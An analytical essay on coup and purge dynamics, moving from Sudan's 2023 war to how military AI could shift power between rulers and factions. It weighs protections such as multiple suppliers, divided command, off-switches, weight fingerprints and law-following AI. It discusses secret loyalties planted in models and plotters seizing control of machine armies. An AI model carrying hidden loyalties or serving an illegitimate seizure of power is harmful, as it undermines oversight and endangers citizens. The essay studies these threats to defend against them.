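In December 2022 Burhan and Hemedti signed an outline agreement with civilian politicians for a return to civilian rule and a single army. It did not settle how quickly the RSF would merge with the army, which wanted the merger done in about two years while the RSF wanted ten. They also disagreed about whether the RSF would answer to the army's commander or to a civilian head of state in the meantime. The parties missed the 1 and 6 April 2023 deadlines for a final agreement. RSF troops then moved close to an air base at Merowe,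 in the north, and on 15 April fighting broke out in Khartoum. Each side says the other attacked first.

A two-year merger would soon have left Hemedti with no force of his own, dependent on Burhan's promises. A ten-year merger would have let the RSF keep recruiting and earning money from gold. The army would then have had to trust the RSF to dissolve itself at the end, when the RSF might be the stronger of the two. Either timetable required one side to give up strength in return for a promise. A senior rank in the merged army would not have solved the problem, since Burhan could have taken it away.

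The timing supports this explanation, because the war began nine days after the second missed deadline. But without knowing who attacked, nobody can say which side was trying to prevent a loss. If both sides were massing troops because they feared being hit first, the advantage of surprise may have mattered more than the timetable.

There are other explanations. Each commander may have expected a quick victory, in which case at least one of them misjudged the odds. The RSF and some civilian politicians blame Islamists from Bashir's regime, who opposed the agreement. Foreign support may also have encouraged both men. Many governments and investigators have accused the United Arab Emirates of arming the RSF, which the Emirates denies, and Egypt has backed the army.

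Misjudgement explains the start of the war better than its length. Powell cites James Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war, each side usually knows what the other can do. The army retook Khartoum in March 2025, and that October the RSF took El Fasher, the army's last major base in Darfur, yet the war went on. Neither side could expect the other to leave it armed and safe after a settlement, which is the commitment problem. AI had no known part in the dispute over the merger.

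### Whether AI makes such shifts more likely

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI improves so fast that a faction can fall far behind within months.
2. Factions can't easily see how far ahead or behind they are.
3. Whoever controls a model can give or withdraw access overnight.
4. Factions will therefore often expect a large, sudden loss of strength, and will sometimes attempt a coup or a purge to prevent it.

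Nobody has documented a coup or purge with this motive, so the conclusion rests on the models and on cases without AI.

In the ratio form of the contest formula, the odds stay the same if both sides improve equally fast, but they shift quickly if one side stops improving. Suppose a faction and a ruler are equally strong, the effect of the ruler's AI doubles every four months, and the faction's AI stays the same because it has lost access to new models. With k = 1, the faction's chance of winning falls from 50% to 33% after four months and 20% after eight. This calculation treats AI as a direct multiplier of strength, which overstates AI's effect.

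A lead that rivals soon erase, like the one in AISI's cyber test, may encourage purges more than coups. If a ruler had a real edge in coercive power for only a month, his rivals would be weak now and expect to recover, which is when Sudduth's model predicts a purge. The rivals would also have a reason to wait rather than attempt a coup. This assumes that the ruler could use a better AI model to arrest them within that month.

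Progress in AI is much easier to hide than a purge. A general's colleagues notice when he loses his post, but they may not notice that a developer has trained a better model and shown it only to the president. Svolik's assumption that allies see the ruler's actions imperfectly therefore fits AI progress better than it fits purges. A ruler who hides a coming advantage in AI may prevent a pre-emptive coup, because his allies don't know that the balance of power is about to shift.

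The same secrecy can also endanger a ruler who has nothing to hide. In the illustration, let r be the faction's estimate of the probability that the ruler is about to gain an edge. If he is, waiting is worth 16 to the faction, and if he isn't, it keeps a half share worth 50. Striking is worth 40, so it strikes when

16r + 50(1 − r) < 40

which means that r is above about 29%. It may attack while thinking it more likely than not that no shift is coming. If the coup would destroy only 5% of the prize, a suspicion of about 8% is enough. A ruler without a secret programme would then gain from letting rivals inspect his AI, as long as they believed that he had shown them everything.

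Developers and governments can change access to AI very quickly, as they did in June 2026, though the Defense Department allowed months to remove Claude. Anthropic had no armed force, so neither case shows much about how soldiers would react.

A ruler has a reason to cut off a faction's AI access suddenly, because advance notice would let the faction strike before it loses the strength to do so. Sudden loss of access is worse for a ruler's rivals than an ordinary dismissal. Sudduth assumes that a purge takes time to weaken its victims, because dismissed officers keep their supporters for a while, as Musharraf did. A military AI system that accepts orders only from current account holders would stop accepting a dismissed general's orders at once. Officers who know this may decide to act before they give the ruler any reason to dismiss them.

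In theory, shifting power in small steps is safer than shifting it all at once. In one model that Powell analyses, a state can give up territory piece by piece without a war because each piece changes the odds only slightly. War follows if a single concession changes the odds enough, and the threshold is 25 points when fighting destroys a fifth of what is at stake. Similarly, a government might avoid a coup by moving one unit at a time to a system under its own control, even if switching every unit overnight would provoke one. However, the officers might foresee the result and resist the first step.

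Continued access is also a poor reward for a faction's loyalty. The ruler can promise it for ten years and end it next week, so it counts for little towards the 24. A copy of the weights on the faction's own hardware is harder to take back and slows the faction's decline, but the faction could also use it in a plot against the ruler. If the copy keeps the faction's chance of winning next year at 40% instead of 20%, fighting next year is worth 32 to it, and the ruler has to offer only 8 more.

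### An edge now and an edge later

A faction doesn't need better AI than the ruler to have this motive for a coup. It needs a reasonable chance of winning today and a much worse one tomorrow. The table applies Powell's condition to several invented cases, again with a fifth of the prize destroyed:

| Faction's chance today | Chance next year | Who has a reason to strike first? |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | Nobody |
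| 80% | 50% | The faction |
| 50% | 20% | The faction |
| 50% | 40% | Nobody |
| 20% | 0% | Nobody |
| 20% | 80% | The ruler |

The faction with a secure 80% chance of winning has the largest lasting advantage and no reason to hurry, since it can demand a good bargain every year. The faction whose chance will fall from 20% to zero is desperate but too weak for a coup to be worthwhile. It might still try one if it expected prison or death either way, a possibility the condition leaves out. The faction that expects its chance to rise from 20% to 80% only has to wait, but that expected rise gives the ruler a strong reason to purge it now.

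Several weaker factions might also combine against one that is about to pull ahead. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model in which any group can eliminate the others if it has more power than the others combined, and the survivors then face the same choice. With four members whose power is 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weakest remove the strongest. They can trust one another afterwards because none of them could overpower the other two. The model's creators compare this to the Soviet leaders' removal of the security chief Lavrentiy Beria after Stalin's death.

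Suppose that only the members with power 3, 4 and 5 remain, and everyone expects better AI to double the strongest member's power to 10. The other two could remove it today, since their combined power is 7. But the member with 4 would then eliminate the member with 3, who loses either way and so has no reason to help. The strongest member could reach 10 unopposed because the member with 4 can't credibly promise to spare the member with 3.

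## Spreading AI among several institutions as a protection against coups

Factions would have less reason to strike early if none of them could get much better AI than the others. Forethought bases much of its advice on this idea. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, divide command over it, and give legislatures, auditors and oversight bodies access to the most capable models. They also want developers to train AI to refuse unlawful orders, which might protect a country even if one person controlled all of its AI.

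### The proposals

Buying from several suppliers limits the damage if one developer plants a secret loyalty in everything it sells. Three robot manufacturers offer no more protection than one if they all use the same developer's model to design or control their machines, so Forethought also wants the AI itself to come from several projects.

Forethought suggests two ways to divide command. An army could keep its present hierarchy and put each small group of machines under a junior officer, so a general could use a large force only through subordinates who might refuse. Or the machines could operate in large groups but act only on orders that several officials had approved, and perhaps a court could veto those orders.

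Requiring several approvals can also hold up lawful orders. In an invented example, each official has an independent 20% chance of being willing to join a coup and a 10% chance of being out of reach in an emergency:

| Approvals needed | Chance that enough officials would join a coup | Chance that the army can't get a lawful order |
|---|---|---|
| One commander | 20% | 10% |
| Two of three officials | 10.4% | 2.8% |
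| All three officials | 0.8% | 27.1% |

Requiring approval from two of three officials is better in both respects than relying on one commander. But a president who appoints all three can choose friends, as Yoon did in South Korea, and their decisions will be far from independent.

How widely to share access depends on the capability. Forethought would make AI for strategy and political analysis public where possible. Where it can't be public, it would give auditors, company staff and legislators from several parties the same access as the head of state. People who protect critical systems should get hacking tools first, under supervision. Several government bodies should oversee AI that develops weapons, but few people should be able to use it. Forethought adds that sharing a model is not enough if one side has most of the computing power, because a president who can run a million copies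 would still have an advantage over a legislature that can run a thousand.

| Proposal | Purpose | Would it stop a ruler whose machines already obey him? |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Keep one developer from controlling every machine | No |
| Divided command | Keep one person from commanding enough machines for a coup | Only if it came first |
| Shared access | Deny anyone an edge in planning, persuasion or inspection | No |
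| Early access for cyber defenders | Deny attackers an edge | No |
| Training AI to refuse unlawful orders | Make AI refuse, whoever commands it | Yes, if the training holds |

### Suppliers in late 2026

The US armed forces have several AI suppliers, though for a time they relied heavily on one. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But in March 2026 Under Secretary Emil Michael told CNBC that the department had realised it was "dependent on this one provider", meaning Anthropic (quoted in Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, 2026). *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the military was using Claude with Palantir's Maven system to plan operations against Iran.

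The department was already adding models from other suppliers. Google's Gemini has been available on its general AI platform since December 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) mentions a plan to put xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. According to Goble's *Has AI Become the Most Powerful Institution Americans Never Approved?*, OpenAI signed an agreement on the evening of 27 February, hours after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. A sworn declaration places Grok close to targeting work in the Iran war, but Daitzman's *When a Guess Becomes a Target* stresses that the public record does not show that Grok chose targets or authorised strikes.

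The AI systems supplied to the military are mostly language models that summarise, plan and advise. Their suppliers command no troops, and a list of contracts does not show how much of the military's work depends on each supplier. Companies have announced several of the major military AI contracts of 2025 and 2026 and described some of the terms, but the full terms and much of the use are classified. *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, overstates the secrecy by calling these contracts national security secrets.

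Less is public about the intelligence agencies, which do not have to list their AI systems in the inventories that other federal agencies publish. Microsoft supplied them with an isolated version of GPT-4 in 2024, and Anthropic and Palantir began offering them Claude later that year. The exclusion of Anthropic presumably affects the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department. The CIA is outside the department.

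China's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands the army and has had sole command of the paramilitary People's Armed Police since 2018. The ordinary police and the main civilian intelligence service belong to two separate ministries. In 2024, researchers linked to the army described a military chatbot they had built on Meta's open Llama model. Army procurement notices from 2025 mention DeepSeek, a Chinese open model, and local police forces have said they use it too. Each service can run its own copy of an open model without anyone else's permission, but all the copies share the original's flaws. China does not publish which models its army and security ministries rely on in operations, or whether one service can inspect or switch off another's. Even fully separate systems would do more to protect Xi from his generals than to limit his own power.

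### One supplier or three

Suppose a plotter has a 10% chance of gaining secret control of any one supplier's machines in a fully automated army. With three suppliers, each equips a third of the army, and the three chances are independent.

| Share of the army that the plotter controls | One supplier | Three suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72.9% |
| One third | – | 24.3% |
| Two thirds | – | 2.7% |
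| All | 10% | 0.1% |

Suppose a coup plotter has a 10% chance of gaining control of any one AI system, independently of the others. If three systems each run a third of the army, instead of one system running all of it, his chance of controlling the whole army falls from 10% to 0.1%, but his chance of controlling at least a third of it rises from 10% to 27.1%. On average he controls a tenth of the army in both cases.

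Whether the country is safer depends on what the other machines do. If they stand down whenever command is in dispute, a third of the army is enough for a coup, and having three suppliers makes one nearly three times as likely. If they fight, the contest formula gives the plotter's overall chance of taking power, assuming that all the machines are equally good and that he always makes the attempt:

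| How sharply strength decides the outcome | One supplier | Three suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 10% | 10% |
| k = 2 | 10% | 7.1% |
| k = 3 | 10% | 5.2% |
| The larger force always wins | 10% | 2.8% |

At k = 1, having three suppliers doesn't reduce the risk, because a plotter's chance of winning equals his share of the army. Three suppliers reduce the risk only when the larger force has a more than proportional advantage. They also bring a 27% chance of fighting between parts of the army in every row of the table.

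Like counterbalancing, spreading AI among several institutions leads to fewer complete seizures of power but more fighting, and in this example more partial seizures too. Unlike the members of De Bruin's counterweights, machines have no position to protect, so whether they resist depends on what their designers decided years earlier.

The table may overstate the danger from a plotter with a third of the army, because he might consider his odds and wait. De Bruin found no such deterrent effect among human plotters, but Forethought expects many would-be coup leaders to be opportunists who would act only if they happened to be in a position to win.

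### When suppliers fail together

Independence is the weakest assumption in the example, because suppliers may train their models on much the same data, rent computers from the same company or use the same AI to write their code. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which commanders who rely on the same models lose the differences in thinking that let people notice what those models miss. Testers who all used the same model to inspect military AI would have a similar problem.

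To see how much this matters, let there be some chance that all three suppliers share the same fate, while each one's risk stays at 10%:

| Chance that the suppliers share one fate | Plotter controls the whole army | At least two thirds | At least one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 27.1% |
| 20% | 2.1% | 4.2% | 23.7% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 18.6% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even a 20% chance that all the suppliers share the same fate makes losing all of them about twenty times as likely as it would be if they were independent, though still much less likely than if there were only one supplier. A president with legal authority over the whole army doesn't have to subvert any supplier, so having more of them offers no protection against him.

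Forethought points out that several suppliers with similarly capable AI could also use it to monitor each other's systems, which is impossible if one of them is far ahead. If monitoring halved the plotter's chance of success with each supplier to 5%, he would have a 14.3% chance of controlling at least a third of the army, and his overall chance of taking power at k = 1 would fall from 10% to 5%. Monitoring is a better reason to use several suppliers than dividing the army between them.

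Forethought also proposes remote off-switches that don't depend on the AI's own judgement. These would be useful against a disloyal third of the army, but a plotter who held the switches for the other two thirds would win without a fight. Different people should therefore hold the switches for different suppliers' machines.

### A civilian body with AI but no soldiers

A legislature or commission with excellent AI might discover a plot early, or show every commander within minutes that an order was forged, but it can't do everything that an armed counterweight does. Its warnings could be very valuable if there are armed people to receive them. Because the outcome depends so much on how many troops fight, a believable warning that brought out the rest of the army could help more than a modest upgrade to the army's weapons. But if the troops have been replaced by machines that all obey the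 plotter, the warning reaches nobody who can use force.

An unarmed body has more power if it holds something that the armed forces need. The best-known precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Theo Lipsky, a US Army officer who teaches at West Point, cites in a War on the Rocks article of November 2026 (summarised in Arabic in Lebanon24's *مَن يملك قرار الحرب عندما تدخل خوارزميات الشركات إلى الجيوش؟*). After the Second World War, Congress debated whether the army or civilians should manage nuclear weapons, and the Act gave them to a civilian commission overseen by a new congressional committee.

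At first the Atomic Energy Commission physically held US nuclear weapons, so the generals needed its cooperation to use them. In 1951, during the Korean War, President Truman transferred nine bombs to the Air Force, and by the end of the decade the armed forces held most of the stockpile. For military AI, the equivalent might be a key that any large group of machines needs in order to act. The history suggests that civilians could hold such a key in peacetime but would come under heavy pressure to give it up in a war.

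Lipsky proposes a similar body for military AI, either a select committee of Congress or a committee of several government agencies. He sees two problems of control: keeping the army loyal to the state and keeping AI in line with human aims. He also accepts that civilian officials might misuse military AI. A committee of agencies would offer little protection against such misuse, since the president controls most agencies, but a congressional committee would be more independent.

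Lipsky would give the body a fixed lifespan so that it doesn't develop permanent interests of its own. That is a sensible way to limit bureaucratic growth, but an institution that is due to close anyway may have less reason to resist a coup. If the body gained real power, a ruler might move against it before it could use that power.

Access to AI would not be enough. Lipsky argues that keeping a person in the decision chain does little if that person doesn't understand the system well enough to notice its errors. The same applies to legislators, who would need their own technical staff and enough computing power to run serious tests.

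### Misuse, theft and central control

Every institution with access to a capability is another place where it can leak. If each has an independent 2% chance of a leak in a year, ten institutions have an 18% chance of at least one. Forethought proposes sharing the use of dangerous models, with logs that several parties review, instead of handing out the weights. A thief would then usually get an account that the developer can close. Monitoring is less effective for hacking tools, because an official looking for flaws to repair does much the same work as one looking for flaws to exploit.

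Secrecy may not protect the most capable models very well. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries don't need to break into the Pentagon because they can copy much of what the underlying public models do through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The copy may be worse than the original, and outsiders can't distill a model they can't query. The argument therefore weakens the case for withholding a capability from auditors when a public model is nearly as good, but it applies less to the best internal models.

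Blocking everyone from using a capability has its own danger. Forethought notes that the first person to get around the safeguards would be the only one able to use it.

Central control might still be safer if it made theft and tampering much harder. Forethought concedes that a single project could reduce racing between developers, spend more on safety and guard its weights better. In the supplier example with k = 2, a single supplier would be safer than three if better security cut the plotter's chance of controlling the supplier's machines from 10% to below 7.1%. If the larger force always won, that chance would have to fall below 2.8%.

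Nobody knows how large the risks are, but they depend on who is likely to attempt a coup. A single guarded project protects well against foreign spies but poorly against its own director, who is already inside and no longer has competitors able to check the project's work. Forethought considers senior insiders the greatest threat, so its preference for several projects makes sense. If a government does centralise AI development, Forethought recommends having courts, legislators and ideally allied countries oversee the project, and letting several companies sell access to its models.

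### Law-following AI

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose a different protection in *Law-Following AI* (2025), published in the *Fordham Law Review*. They want AI agents, especially in government, to serve their principals only within the law. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains, such an agent would refuse to break the law even when doing so would serve the person giving it orders. O'Keefe and his co-authors compare this with the law on human agents, who keep their own duty to obey the law while working for someone else. Without that duty, an employer could profit from harm his agents did to others.

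Training military machines to refuse unlawful orders would restore a check that is lost when they replace soldiers who could refuse. This works even against a president with no armed rivals, whereas sharing access to AI among institutions and using several suppliers do not. It could therefore constrain a ruler better than rivalry between institutions does, provided that the machines can recognise an unlawful order and that nobody can remove their training.

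Recognising an unlawful order is hard when officials disagree about the law. Forethought considers several ways for AI to settle unclear cases and finds a danger in each. If the AI follows the intent of the people who wrote its rules, those people gain too much power. If it defers to a committee or a supreme court, that body could stage a coup. If it interprets the text by itself, someone may find a loophole. Forethought mainly recommends searching for difficult cases before deployment, including absurd ones, and testing both the rules and the models on them.

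Laws written for people may also fail to cover what AI makes possible. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI, and that legal concepts such as intent are hard to apply to machines. For example, it may be lawful for one official to read officers' public posts, but a ruler could work out whom to purge by having an AI system read all of them every day.

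A gradual self-coup is harder still to prevent with law-following AI, because the ruler changes the law as he goes. In Venezuela, an AI system that faithfully obeyed courts full of loyalists would have helped the government. Law-following AI is much more useful against an abrupt seizure of power, such as an order to drag lawmakers out of their chamber.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, already contains a broader rule. The rule is meant to avoid a takeover by people who would "illegitimately and non-collaboratively seize power", as quoted in Briefly's *How Much Control Should the US Government Have Over AI*. That could cover a seizure of power that broke no law. Lipsky objects that the document sets out values without the firm rules and division of powers found in the US Constitution. He suggests that the military either give its AI systems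 clear standing instructions or work with developers to write its own rules for use in training. He considers the second option more ambitious, and it would also give the military more say over what its AI systems refuse to do.

A developer or government can also run a version with different limits. In *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, Nossel argues that Anthropic implicitly offers one Claude with firm ethical constraints and another that will do nearly anything the Pentagon wants. Outsiders therefore have to check which version an army is using. Forethought suggests storing a digital fingerprint of each model's weights in several places and checking it regularly. The fingerprint shows whether anyone has changed the model since training, but not whether it was safe originally, so auditors also need to examine the training. Rules built into AI thus depend on rival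 institutions that can verify them.

Competition between suppliers can also weaken the rules. According to Small Wars Journal, legal scholars call the American system "regulation by contract" because procurement officers and companies negotiate the limits on military AI instead of Congress setting them. If each of three suppliers independently has a 70% chance of insisting on a limit, the chance that all three insist is only 34%, and a government needs just one supplier willing to drop it.

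Forethought had hoped that contracts would bind governments because neither side can change the terms alone. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 partly supports this, since the department did not get the terms it wanted from that company. But according to the company's statement in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the department also threatened to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry. A statute that required every supplier's military AI to refuse unlawful domestic orders would keep a president from switching to a more compliant company. However, all the suppliers' systems would then follow the same rule and share its loopholes.
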